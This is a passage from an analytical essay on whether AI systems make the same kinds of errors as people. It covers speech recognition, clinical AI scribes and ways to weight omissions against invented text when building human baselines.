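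People and models made some similar errors even on the test with the negative correlation. Three of four people named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened. The models accepted a false premise, or solved the familiar version of a riddle whose details had changed, in 8% of their wrong answers. Three of four people also left out or added a letter when they listed the capital letters in a sentence, and 40% of the models' failures were similar near misses, such as a count that was off by one. Kelly and colleagues used a language model to classify the models' errors but gave only examples of the human ones, so it is unclear how often people and models made each kind.

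The digit study compared kinds of error and found differences, while the study of everyday scenes compared which questions were hard and found similarities. What each study compared may partly explain these results, but the task also matters. Amouyal and colleagues used the same models and procedure for all their sentences, yet GPT-5 was right on 46.8% of garden-path sentences and 93.7% of the others, compared with 25.8% and 32.4% for people. They suggest that the other sentences mainly strain working memory, where models have an advantage, whereas a garden-path sentence requires the reader to abandon a first interpretation. The digit test fits this explanation, since models without an artificial limit forgot nothing. But the reading conditions may have widened the gap between people and models, because people saw each word once and models had the whole sentence.

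The effect of the task also depends on the strength of the model. GPT-5's accuracy on garden-path sentences rose from 46.8% at low reasoning effort to nearly 90% at high effort, so a difficulty it had shared with people largely disappeared with more reasoning.

Stronger models do not always become less human-like, though. In the everyday scenes, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 were right 90% and 87% of the time but matched people less closely than gemma-4-12b, which was right 61% of the time. But on the abstract puzzles, the more accurate models' errors were harder to tell from people's. The results may differ partly because the puzzle classifier used only wrong answers, while the comparison of everyday scenes included right ones. In that comparison, a difference in accuracy between a model and people limited how closely they could match, as it does with kappa.

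The scoring of the everyday scenes may also have put the strongest models at a disadvantage. Studdiford and Lupyan could measure how strongly gemma-4-12b preferred each completion, but they recorded only whether DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 were right or wrong, and a cruder measure tends to lower a correlation. Comparing only wrong answers avoids the limit from unequal accuracy, but it leaves fewer errors to compare as models improve. On the 56 puzzles that LeGris and colleagues used to compare errors, GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort made 221 errors that the method could explain, while Qwen3.5-27B made 112.

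## Should a human-level claim require the same kinds of error?

Under a stricter standard than human parity, a system would count as human-level only if it also made roughly the same mix of errors as people. Microsoft's 2016 recogniser would have failed this standard on CallHome, because it left out fewer words than the professional transcribers and wrote more wrong words. Whether this difference should count against a system depends largely on who uses its output and how.

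### Harm and the chance of noticing it

One argument for requiring the same kinds of error is that a person and an AI system with the same error rate can do very different amounts of damage, because some kinds of error are more harmful than others and some are harder for a reader to notice. People who hear that a system is human-level will expect it to do about as much damage as a person would. The label therefore misleads them unless the kinds of error match too.

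Koenecke and colleagues support the starting point by comparing invented text with ordinary mishearings. A reader who finds "orchestra violence" in a transcript can work out that the speaker said "orchestra violins". An invented sentence gives no such clue, and a reader may quote it as the speaker's own words. Koenecke and colleagues argue that such an error can affect someone's job or education and permanently change what a reader thinks of them, even if both kinds of error raise the word error rate equally. They did not test what readers notice, though, and some mishearings are also hard to spot, such as "Thursday" for "Friday".

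The harm that errors cause is a good reason to publish the kinds of error and their consequences, but a weak reason to require that the kinds match people's. An evaluator concerned about harm should measure it directly, because the mix of errors is only a rough substitute. A system could match people's mix exactly and still do more harm by dropping more negations. A system whose only errors were missing "um"s would fail a standard that required the same mix, although hardly anyone would be worse off.

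### Checks designed for human mistakes

Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, give a different reason to care about the kinds of error. Institutions have had a long time to develop checks against the mistakes people make. Casinos rotate their dealers because people make mistakes when they do one task for too long, and hospital staff count surgical instruments so that none are left inside a patient.

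Such checks work because human mistakes follow familiar patterns. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, so a checker who finds one error knows where to look for more. People also tend to admit ignorance in the areas where they make mistakes, and the same person will often answer "I don't know" to other calculus questions. Schneier and Sanders argue that language models make mistakes fairly evenly across topics and are equally confident whether right or wrong. If so, existing checks would catch fewer of a model's errors than of a person's, even if both made the same number.

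The claim about clustering is too strong, because some AI errors do cluster. GPT-4o's errors on quiz questions were concentrated on those whose answers had no Wikipedia article, and Whisper is more likely to invent text when a recording has long stretches without speech. AI scribes listen to a medical consultation and write the clinical note. In a US Veterans Health Administration study, they had particular trouble with background noise and with clinicians who wore masks, according to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors.

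Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, also found clusters of errors. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to record patients' medicines from 100 simulated interviews, which pharmacists had filmed with smart glasses. Dates of birth made up under 5% of the entries but 9 of the 36 wrong ones. Another ten were mistakes in the name or strength of a medicine that combines several drugs.

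A weaker version of the claim still holds, because models' errors may cluster in places where a checker used to human errors wouldn't think to look. For example, a pharmacist reviewing a colleague's work might double-check an unusual combination of drugs but not the patient's date of birth.

The claim about admitting ignorance has more support, at least for speech recognition. The recogniser that Harrington and colleagues studied usually wrote something even where trained listeners could not make out the words. But a system can also report gaps. In the filmed interviews, all ten omissions were entries that Gemini had marked as missing, although the information was in the recording. It probably helped that the form had a field for each detail.

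People do not always signal their doubts either. *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis et al., 2022) describes a case in which a doctor wrote in a note that a patient's wife and children had been vomiting, when the patient had said that only one child had.

A direct test would ask people and a model the same questions, record how sure each was, and compare how often each was wrong when sure. Schneier and Sanders, writing in January 2025, before the current models, give examples but no such test. They also acknowledge some similarities. For example, rewording a question can change a model's answer, as it can change people's answers in opinion polls.

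Even if Schneier and Sanders are right about both patterns, a system need not make human-like errors to be safe. They suggest that developers could train models to make more human-like mistakes, by penalising unintelligible ones more heavily, or that institutions could build new checks. One such check is to ask a model the same question repeatedly in slightly different ways and combine the answers, though people would be too annoyed to put up with being questioned this way. Whether a system's errors look human matters mainly to organisations that rely on their old checks instead of ones that suit the system.

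### Errors that reach the next step

Transcripts and notes are often used to produce something else, such as a summary or a bill. If that next step can correct some kinds of error but not others, a system with the same error rate as humans but a different mix of errors may cause more problems later.

*Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* gives a small example. It used simulated consultations containing 20 interpreter errors and checked which ones two commercial AI scribes carried over into the clinical note.

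| Interpreter's error | Carried over by scribe A | Carried over by scribe B |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 6 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Substitution | 4 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Addition | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

Missing information usually stayed missing, while most of the four additions disappeared. Four is far too few to establish a difference, but the result shows that omissions could be more damaging in some later steps, even if invented additions are worse for someone reading a transcript.

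Errors were also more likely to reach the note when the patient had been speaking. One scribe carried over 8 of the ten errors in what patients said and 3 of the ten in what clinicians said, and the other carried over 10 and 2. The scribes could probably recover more of the clinicians' meaning because the clinicians spoke the language of the note. A hospital would therefore learn more by testing the whole process, from speech to finished note, than by checking whether a scribe's mix of errors matches a person's.

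### Why copy human errors at all?

The simplest objection to requiring the same kinds of error is that human errors are not a standard of quality. On CallHome, IBM's best transcriber left out far fewer common words than Microsoft's vendor. A recogniser that left out as few as IBM's transcriber would make a different mix of errors from the vendor, and it would be absurd to mark it down for that.

A defender of the stricter standard could allow a system to make fewer errors of any kind than people do, but not more. This would allow improvement while protecting readers from kinds of error they do not expect. However, it would also rule out a system that made 3 omissions where a person made 30, if the system made one more insertion than the person. Most people would probably accept that exchange unless the insertion was very harmful. To decide which exchanges to accept, an evaluator has to judge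 how harmful each kind of error is.

### Weighing the error rate against the mix

Suppose a person and a model each make 50 errors transcribing the same recording, and that each omission does 1 unit of harm, each substitution 2 and each insertion 10. Harm could be measured in minutes of correction time or in some other way.

| | Omissions | Substitutions | Insertions | Total errors | Total cost |
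|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 30 | 17 | 3 | 50 | 30 + 34 + 30 = 94 |
| Model | 15 | 20 | 15 | 50 | 15 + 40 + 150 = 205 |

The model does more than twice as much damage as the person at the same error rate. Its average damage per error is 205 / 50 = 4.1, so with the same mix of errors it could make only about 94 / 4.1 = 23 before doing more damage than the person. A claim of human parity based on 50 errors each would be true but misleading. A model with 20 errors would do less damage than the person despite its worse mix.

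These costs are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. The last column below gives the number of errors at which the model would break even, assuming its mix of error types stayed the same.

| Cost of an omission, substitution, insertion | Person | Model | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1, 2, 2 | 70 | 85 | 41 |
| 1, 2, 10 | 94 | 205 | 23 |
| 1, 2, 50 | 214 | 805 | 13 |
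| 10, 2, 10 | 364 | 340 | 54 |

The more harmful an insertion is assumed to be, the closer the break-even point gets to 10 errors, where the model would make three insertions, the same number as the person. In the bottom row, the model does less damage than the person. That row's weighting might suit a list of medicines, where leaving out a drug can be as dangerous as adding one.

There is a simple rule behind the table. Compared with the person, the model makes 15 fewer omissions, 3 more substitutions and 12 more insertions. At 50 errors each, it therefore does less damage whenever

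cost of an omission > 0.2 × cost of a substitution + 0.8 × cost of an insertion

With substitutions at 2 and insertions at 10, an omission would have to cost more than 8.4.

If an error does harm only when the reader misses it, its expected harm is the harm it does when missed multiplied by the probability of missing it. Suppose a missed substitution and a missed insertion each do 20 units of harm, but readers miss 10% of substitutions and 50% of insertions. The expected harm is then 2 units for a substitution and 10 for an insertion, the same values as in the original example. A tool that highlighted text with no speech behind it might reduce the share of missed insertions to 10%. The expected harm of an insertion would then fall to 2, and the model could make 41 errors instead of 23 before it did more damage than the person, even though it was no more accurate than before.

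The mix of errors alone can be misleading, as the filmed interviews show. Menz and colleagues also ran their scribe on the sound alone, and it made 358 omissions and 52 wrong entries. With video, it made 10 omissions and 36 wrong entries. Wrong entries rose from 13% of the errors to 78%, so the mix looks much worse. But the scribe made fewer errors of both kinds with video, so that version is better however the two kinds are weighted.

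When one kind of error becomes rarer and another more common, the comparison depends on how harmful each kind is. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* (Verma, Bains and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Anthropic's Claude on five simulated cases. The newer version omitted 9.3% of the important details, down from 21.6%, and the rate of partly wrong or incomplete details fell from 7.9% to 6.4%, but the rate of unsupported additions rose from 1.3% to 3.9%. If a partial error is as harmful as an omission, the newer version is better unless an addition is more than about five times as harmful. With only five cases, the rise in additions could be due to chance.

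### Do clinical notes show the same contrast?

In the invented example, people mostly leave things out and models more often add them. Clinical notes are a useful test of this assumption, although they are summaries rather than transcripts. An omission is a relevant fact that a clinician thinks the note should have included, and a hallucination is a statement that nothing in the consultation supports.

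In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had doctors check, sentence by sentence, 450 notes that GPT-4 wrote from consultation transcripts using various prompts. Hallucinations appeared in 1.47% of the sentences in the notes, and 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts contained relevant information that the notes left out. These percentages can't be compared directly because the transcripts were almost four times as long as the notes. On average, each note had 3.8 omissions and 0.4 hallucinations, or about nine omissions for every hallucination.

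The doctors classed an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. They rated 44% of the hallucinations as major but only 16.7% of the omissions. Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to lead to harm, which is true per error. But omissions were so much more common that they made up 286 of the 370 major errors.

Other researchers have also found more omissions than hallucinations in AI notes. In Taylor, Jost and colleagues' *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026), doctors reported omissions in 18% of 356 drafts and hallucinations in 11.5%. They rated 9 of the 41 hallucinations and 7 of the 64 omissions as posing a serious risk. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* reports that Grolleau and colleagues (2026) found omissions in 25 of 100 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro and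 hallucinations in two.

These figures show that the models omitted more than they invented, but not how people compare. Finding that out requires scoring clinicians' notes in the same way, which a few researchers have done. Asgari and colleagues did so in one of their 18 experiments, using notes that members of their clinical team wrote from the transcripts. The clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's and fewer omissions, the opposite of what was expected. The article's main text gives no counts for this comparison, and all its authors worked for Tortus AI, whose product supplied the initial prompts.

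Moramarco and colleagues used the same collection of mock consultations three years earlier. Five family doctors each corrected five notes per consultation, without being told that a doctor had written one of the five. The models that wrote the other four were much weaker than current ones, and their notes contained more errors of both kinds.

*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compared summaries written by doctors and by GPT-4 Turbo for 100 hospital stays. Reviewers who did not know who had written each summary checked both against the full hospital notes. The model made more errors overall (2.91 per summary, compared with 1.82 for the doctors), mainly because it omitted twice as much. The doctors' summaries had slightly more hallucinations, but the difference could have been due to chance. Doctors may also have included things they knew that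 weren't in the notes, which the reviewers would have counted as hallucinations.

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) found the same contrast as in the invented example. The study compared notes by an AI scribe with notes that doctors wrote from the same recordings of 97 clinic visits. The AI notes were more thorough, but reviewers found more hallucinations in them. Some of the researchers worked for Suki, the company that makes the scribe.

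| | People | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mock consultations: wrong statements per note | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| Mock consultations: omissions per note | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| Hospital stays: inaccuracies per summary | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Hospital stays: omissions per summary | 0.86 | 1.75 |
| Hospital stays: hallucinations per summary | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Clinic visits: reviews reporting a hallucination | 20% | 31% |
| Clinic visits: thoroughness out of 5 | 3.80 | 4.22 |

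The length of the notes may explain part of the disagreement. A longer note leaves out less but has more room for mistakes. Reviewers found the AI notes from clinic visits more thorough but less succinct, and the model's summaries of hospital stays more concise but less complete. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, which compared 292 pairs of summaries at a Dutch hospital, also found the model's more concise, less complete and about equally correct. The mock consultations do not fit this pattern, because the doctors' notes were both shorter and more complete, but the models there were weak.

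Prompts can also change the mix of errors. Asgari and colleagues revised one type of prompt over several rounds and reduced major omissions in 25 notes from 61 to 0, while hallucinations hardly changed (from 4 to 3). A developer could therefore meet or fail a requirement to match the human mix of errors by rewriting the prompt.

AI notes do not always leave out less than human notes when they summarise a conversation. In the Veterans Health Administration study, 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five standardised visits. According to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), the human notes scored higher in every case, and the AI notes did worse on thoroughness as well as accuracy. The researchers scored quality rather than counting each kind of error, so their results do not show what proportion of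 the errors were of each kind.

The clinical studies also give some idea of how to weight insertions against omissions. In the study by Asgari and colleagues, doctors rated hallucinations as major 2.6 times as often as omissions. In the study by Taylor and colleagues, doctors were about twice as likely to call a hallucination a serious risk. In the hospital stays, reviewers rated 11 errors as capable of causing permanent harm, and ten of them were omissions. None of this supports a general rule that an insertion is ten times as bad as an omission. If an insertion counted as twice as bad, the model in the invented example would break even at 41 errors rather than 23.

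### Can a person and a machine catch each other's errors?

Differences between human and AI errors can also be an advantage. Suppose a person and a model each get 100 of 1,000 items wrong, and a supervisor who can always find the right answer reviews every item on which the two disagree. If they give the same wrong answer on 50 items, the supervisor reviews 100 items and 50 errors remain. If they give the same wrong answer on only 10, the supervisor reviews 180 items but only 10 errors remain.

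This argument counts against requiring the person and the model to fail on the same items. It has less bearing on error composition, which can match even if they never fail on the same item.

Medical diagnosis provides some evidence that combining people and AI helps. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) report in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* that groups with both do best on written cases. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, the clinician and the AI assessed each case separately, and the AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians averaged 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% using ordinary resources.

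However, the AI alone scored 90%, so using it helped the clinicians but did not raise their score above the AI's own. If these scores were the shares of cases each got right, and the errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on only 2.5% of cases (0.25 × 0.10). A perfect way of choosing between their answers would then reach 97.5%. The clinicians scored far below this, perhaps because they could not always tell when the AI was right. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes an earlier trial, from 2024, that found an even smaller benefit. Doctors scored 76% with a language model and 74% without it, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided doctors.

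The kind of error affects whether a person catches it. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, 50 AI drafts contained six omissions and one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who edited the draft with the invention removed the false detail, and the least experienced left it in. But when the same doctors wrote their own notes on the six cases with omissions, they left out the same item as the AI 58% of the time. A reviewer is unlikely to restore something they would have left out themselves, though the researchers think the omitted details mattered little.

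Fluent text can also make people less careful, which matters because different errors are useful only if somebody notices them. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* describes a study in which junior doctors edited AI-written hospital summaries less often than doctor-written ones, even though senior doctors found more inaccuracies in the AI-written summaries.

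### What different uses require

An employer who wants to replace a worker with an AI system needs the system to do no more damage than the worker after the usual checks, but its errors do not have to match the worker's. To judge this, the employer needs to count the errors of each kind, estimate the harm they do, and test the system with the people and software that will use its output. The employer should compare the system with workers under ordinary conditions and may also want a separate limit on very harmful errors, since the average harm can be low even when a rare error is disastrous.

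Researchers who use a model to stand in for human participants need a much closer match, and a lower error rate can make the model less useful. Suppose that 20% of people misread one version of a form and 5% misread another. A model that reads both perfectly would make the forms look equally clear. To be a good substitute, a model has to make errors on the same questions as people, choose similar wrong answers, and respond in the same way when the wording changes. It should also reproduce the differences between people, because a hundred runs of a model that always behaves like the average person can't replace a hundred participants. Success at imitating people on one task is poor evidence that a model will imitate them well on another. For example, giving GPT-5.4 people's results on one memory test hardly helped it imitate them on a different one.

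A scientist who wants to model the mind needs all of this, plus evidence about how the errors arise. One way to get it is to change the conditions, for instance by allowing less time or adding a distraction, and check whether people's errors and the model's change together. The scientist also needs to rule out differences in what people and the model see, since just blurring the pictures made vision models' errors considerably more human-like.

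A system that checks people's work should make different errors from theirs and be good at recognising the errors they make. Evaluators can't establish this from the system's own error rate alone. They should give it real work containing known errors and measure how many it catches and how often it raises a false alarm. If 50 of a text's 1,000 statements are wrong, a checker that flags 40 of those errors and 5% of the correct statements will flag about 88 statements, fewer than half of which are wrong.

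The kinds of error it misses matter too. With the original weights of 1, 2 and 10, the ten errors left in the text would score 10 in total if all were omissions and 100 if all were insertions.

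## How should a human baseline be built so that it shows kinds of error?

An employer who wants to weigh a transcriber's omissions against a speech recogniser's insertions needs a human baseline that counts both. Existing guidance on baselines covers many possible problems but includes hardly anything about kinds of error.

In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) advise researchers to plan for the differences between people and algorithms, give both the same trials, and follow the usual practices of experimental psychology. They suggest reporting "patterns of false positives and false negatives" as well as accuracy. This works for yes-or-no tests, but they offer no way to sort other mistakes.

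Their own experiment shows what an average can hide. An image classifier and 134 people had to recognise five classes of computer-generated object after seeing five examples of each, and a sixth class after seeing one. On the hard trials, the classifier was more accurate than people on the first five classes (79.6% against 71.9%) but about half as accurate on the sixth (36.7% against 70.4%).

Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, focus mainly on explaining differences between people and machines, and their checklist has no item on classifying errors. It includes matching the test conditions, and one of their experiments shows why. Earlier researchers had cropped photographs until people could no longer recognise the object. At the last step, people's accuracy fell by 71 percentage points and the machines'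 by only 14, but those researchers had chosen the crops by testing people. When Funke and colleagues chose crops by testing a machine, its score fell by 99 points, and machines no longer appeared insensitive to the cropping. The two machine figures are not strictly comparable because they come from different networks.

In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) come closest to addressing this question. They call a system human-level if it matches people's accuracy, and human-like if it also has similar uncertainty, spread of answers and errors. They recommend collecting answers from real people, keeping the whole spread of answers instead of only the most common one, and asking people how confident they are. They don't explain how to sort errors by kind, and they limit their advice to tests of human-likeness.

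In one study, 117 people answered questions from nine existing AI tests, and on average they agreed with the official answer only 69.7% of the time. On a test of whether remarks were supportive, agreement was 45%, where guessing would give 50%. People rated one remark 69 out of 100 for supportiveness, although its official label was "unsupportive". An evaluator who counted all these disagreements as human errors would be including many errors in the answer key.

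The most detailed rules for reporting a baseline are in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for tests of whether AI models have dangerous chemical or biological knowledge. Under these rules, a developer who uses a human baseline should report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and motivated, how much time and which tools they had, and their scores with a measure of uncertainty. If people graded the answers, the developer should also report how much the graders agreed. None of the standard's 28 criteria concerns kinds of error, so a developer could meet them all and still publish only total scores for the people and the model.

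Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard, which all three had helped to write, to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. No report even partly met seven of the 23 criteria they counted. The Gemini report gave no human scores, so Reed and colleagues added some from other publications. Against those scores, Gemini did better than experts on three tests and about as well on the other three.

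However, the added scores for one virology test came from a harder version, in which the experts had to select every correct answer, while Gemini had to select only one. Reed and colleagues point this out, and another of their examples suggests how much the format matters. OpenAI's o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the easier version, but 44% and 35% on the harder one. The review covers only three reports from spring 2025, so it cannot show how developers report their tests now.

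### Errors that the test itself causes

Some errors reflect the test more than the person or system taking it. To identify them, Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows the distinction in linguistics between competence, which is what a person or system knows, and performance, which is what they do when tested. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" knows the right form but made a slip. If the same speaker fails to understand Mandarin, it is because they don't know the language. Counting errors alone doesn't distinguish these two cases. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the same distinction to language models.

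Firestone gives an example of a machine error that comes partly from the answer format. Image classifiers confidently label certain meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. A person would describe that pattern as grey bars on a swirling background, but the classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels too, people picked the machine's answer more often than chance.

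Test conditions can also cause human errors. Kang and colleagues included questions from V*, a test of finding small details in large images. Published human accuracy on V* is 98.95%, but their participants reached only 60.6%, even when they knew the question and had unlimited time to look. The two figures come from different sets of questions, but Kang and colleagues also suggest that some details may have been too small to see because the images had a fixed size on the screen. V* and two other tests provided 30% of all the questions, but 76% of those that strong models got right and most people got wrong.

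In transcription, a rule about whether gaps are allowed could change the kinds of error people make without changing how well they hear. Suppose a transcriber cannot make out 20 words. If the rules allow gaps, the transcript has 20 omissions. If the transcriber has to write something for every word and always guesses wrong, the transcript has 20 substitutions. The word error rate is the same, but the transcriber looks cautious under the first rule and careless under the second.

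Firestone proposes limiting the machine as people are limited, limiting people as the machine is limited, or giving each a version of the task that suits it. Which limits to remove depends on the claim being tested. Typing mistakes should count when a machine is compared with a transcription company, because the company's customers receive them, but not when the comparison is of how well people and machines hear.

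A difference that survives these checks may still not be deep. Firestone's example of a deep difference was that people easily judge whether two shapes are the same, while several image networks could hardly learn to do so. The following year, Funke and colleagues trained a larger network of a standard type, and it did well on all the test's problems of this kind. The earlier failure apparently depended on the size of the networks and how researchers trained them.

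### A protocol for transcription

Suppose a company wants to claim that its speech recogniser makes no more errors than professional transcribers on recordings of town council meetings, and also to show which errors each makes.

The claim determines whom the company should recruit. It needs professionals who already transcribe meetings, working at their usual pace and for their usual pay. It should leave out its own researchers because, as Cowley and colleagues warn, researchers have fixed ideas about how to do the task. A smaller second group could have more time, as IBM's transcribers did. Comparing the two groups would show which kinds of error disappear with more time.

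The company should choose the recordings at random, before anyone runs the recogniser on them, and keep the pauses and breaks, since some recognisers invent text there. Recent meetings are best because the recogniser is less likely to have trained on them. Cowley and colleagues suggest that researchers might exclude trials that people would find too difficult or frustrating. That helps keep participants motivated, but here it would remove the mumbled passages where people are most likely to leave words out.

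People and the recogniser should get the same audio and the same background material. The company could score five-minute extracts but give both sides the entire recording, the agenda and a list of councillors' names. The instructions should say whether to write down fillers and should allow anyone who is unsure to mark a passage as unclear. If the recogniser can't use the list of names, the company should report that. It could also have a few people work without the list to find out how many wrong names the list prevents.

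Two people who are not part of the test should each transcribe the audio, and a third should settle their differences to produce the reference transcript. The first two should work from the audio alone rather than correct the recogniser's text, because people easily overlook errors in a transcript that already reads well, as Harrington and colleagues found. The reference will still contain mistakes, so wherever a tested transcript differs from it, a checker should listen again and choose between the two versions without knowing which is which. The reference can then be corrected on the same terms whether the better version came from a person or the recogniser.

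The company should leave passages that remain unclear out of the main error rates, but record whether each side guessed, marked a gap or silently skipped the words. Marked gaps and silent omissions should count as different kinds of error, because readers can see that words are missing only if the gap is marked.

At least three people should transcribe each extract. With only one, nobody could tell a general human tendency from a personal habit, such as leaving out every "okay". Kang and colleagues had four to nine online participants for each question under each viewing condition, and Cowley and colleagues had 50 for each trial, but transcribing an extract takes far longer than clicking an answer. If twelve people each transcribed a quarter of the extracts, every extract would have three transcripts and the result wouldn't depend on only three people. The company should report the average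 and the range, not just the best person's result.

Before scoring anything, the company should use practice recordings to write its normalisation rules, then publish the rules. Once researchers can see the results, they may correct for differences that count against one side and overlook those that count against the other. The rules should also settle what counts as one error, such as whether "some of us" for "summer's" is one mishearing or three mistakes.

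Two raters should then label each error without knowing who made it. They should hear the audio and see the reference and the transcript, both without punctuation or capitals so that the style doesn't reveal the source. The labels could be wrong word, missing word, extra word, invented passage, typing slip and marked gap. The raters could also judge severity by whether the error would mislead a resident about what the council said or decided.

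The raters should also guess whether each error came from a person or the recogniser. If they are usually right, they were not really blind to the source. In Stolcke and Droppo's guessing game, players did little better than chance, so hiding the source can work, although an obvious invention might still reveal that the error was the recogniser's. The company should report the raters' agreement, corrected for chance. If they often disagree about severity, any calculation of harm will be unreliable.

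The results should give the rate of each kind of error for the recogniser and for each person, with confidence intervals, and the agreement between people as a ceiling for the agreement between people and the recogniser. The company should also publish the individual responses. An invented extract from such a file might look like this:

| Place in recording | Reference | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Recogniser |
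|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting 4, 12:31 | fifteen thousand | fifteen thousand | fifty thousand | fifteen thousand | fifty thousand |
| Meeting 4, 40:02 | (silence) | (nothing) | (nothing) | (nothing) | thank you |
| Meeting 7, 03:15 | not approved | not approved | not approved | (marked unclear) | approved |

Other researchers could use this file to check the labels, calculate kappa, or weight each kind of error by how harmful they think it is, none of which is possible with a single error rate. Kang and colleagues plan a similar release, with all 35,136 human responses and the models' answers to the same questions. If the recordings are confidential, the company could still publish the labels without the audio or text.

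### How many segments are enough?

The rarest kind of error that matters determines how much audio the test needs. Suppose that the recogniser invents text in a share p of all 10-second segments. If the segments are independent, the chance of seeing at least one invention in n segments is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1% and n = 300, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Solving for the n that gives a 95% chance leads to a simple rule:

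n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3 / p

| Segments with an invention | Segments needed for a 95% chance of seeing one | Amount of audio |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 5 minutes |
| 1% | 299 | 50 minutes |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 8.3 hours |

The rule also works in reverse, so if 300 segments contain no inventions, the company can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. But a rate just below 1% would still mean nearly 3,600 inventions in 1,000 hours of meetings.

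Measuring the rate takes far more audio than finding one case. If the company finds invented text in three of 300 segments, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%. The company would need about 4,700 segments, or 13 hours of audio, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a recogniser that invents text in 1% of segments and people who do so in 0.5%.

Even these numbers are too low if inventions cluster in certain recordings, such as those with a long break. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of segments by

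1 + (m − 1)r

where m is the number of segments from each recording and r is the correlation between segments of the same recording. A five-minute extract has 30 segments. If r is 0.1, the divisor is 3.9, so 300 segments from ten meetings provide about as much information on the rate as 77 from separate meetings. The company should therefore take short extracts from many meetings instead of long ones from a few.

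Running the recogniser several times on the same audio is worthwhile, because the text Whisper made up often changed between runs in the tests by Koenecke and colleagues. But repeated runs, like extra transcribers, show how much the results vary on those recordings and give little information about other recordings.

Sampling more of the audio where inventions are likely takes fewer segments than sampling at random. Suppose 5% of segments contain a long pause, and the recogniser invents text in 18% of these but only 0.1% of the others. The overall rate is about 1%, so 300 random segments would contain about three inventions. If the company instead takes 150 segments of each type, it can expect about 27, enough to begin describing them. To estimate the overall rate, it then has to weight the two groups by how common they are, or the recogniser will look about nine times worse than it is. It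 also needs enough ordinary segments, because finding no inventions in 150 of them is compatible with a rate of up to 2%.

### Long, open-ended work

Unlike transcription, many tasks have no single correct result to use as a reference. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on 240 freelance projects, including architecture, game development and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken a professional more than 11.5 hours. Three evaluators compared the agent's work with the professional's and decided by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The best agent tested in October 2025 succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

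Mazeika and colleagues also classified the agents' failures, using evaluators' written reasons from about 400 evaluations. They found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' deliverables, missing or incomplete parts in 35.7%, corrupted or unusable files in 17.6%, and inconsistencies, such as a house that looked different from one view to the next, in 14.8%, with some deliverables having several of these problems. These figures describe the agents of 2025, and newer agents may fail in other ways.

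There are no such figures for the professionals. Mazeika and colleagues treat each professional's work as a "gold-standard deliverable" that successfully completes the project, so a professional cannot be scored as failing. An evaluator could rate an agent's work as better than the professional's, but this rating does not record what was wrong with the professional's. The professionals' work is probably also better than average, since most of it came from freelancers who chose which past work to sell, and the researchers then removed unsuitable projects. This design is a reasonable way to test whether agents can produce acceptable work, but it cannot show whether agents and professionals make different kinds of mistakes.

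The evaluators also knew which version was the professional's. They agreed 94.4% of the time, but with so few successes this is little evidence of how reliably they recognised one. Two evaluators who each accepted 3% of the agents' work at random would also agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues audited every deliverable that evaluators had marked as successful, which guards against accepting bad work but not against rejecting good work.

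To compare kinds of error, the researchers would need a second professional to do each project from the same brief. Evaluators would then judge that work and the agent's against the brief, without knowing who had produced which. Repeating all the test projects would cost about $144,000 at their original prices. A random sample of 60 would cost about $38,000 at the average price and give a 95% chance of seeing any given kind of failure that affects at least 5% of professionals' work.

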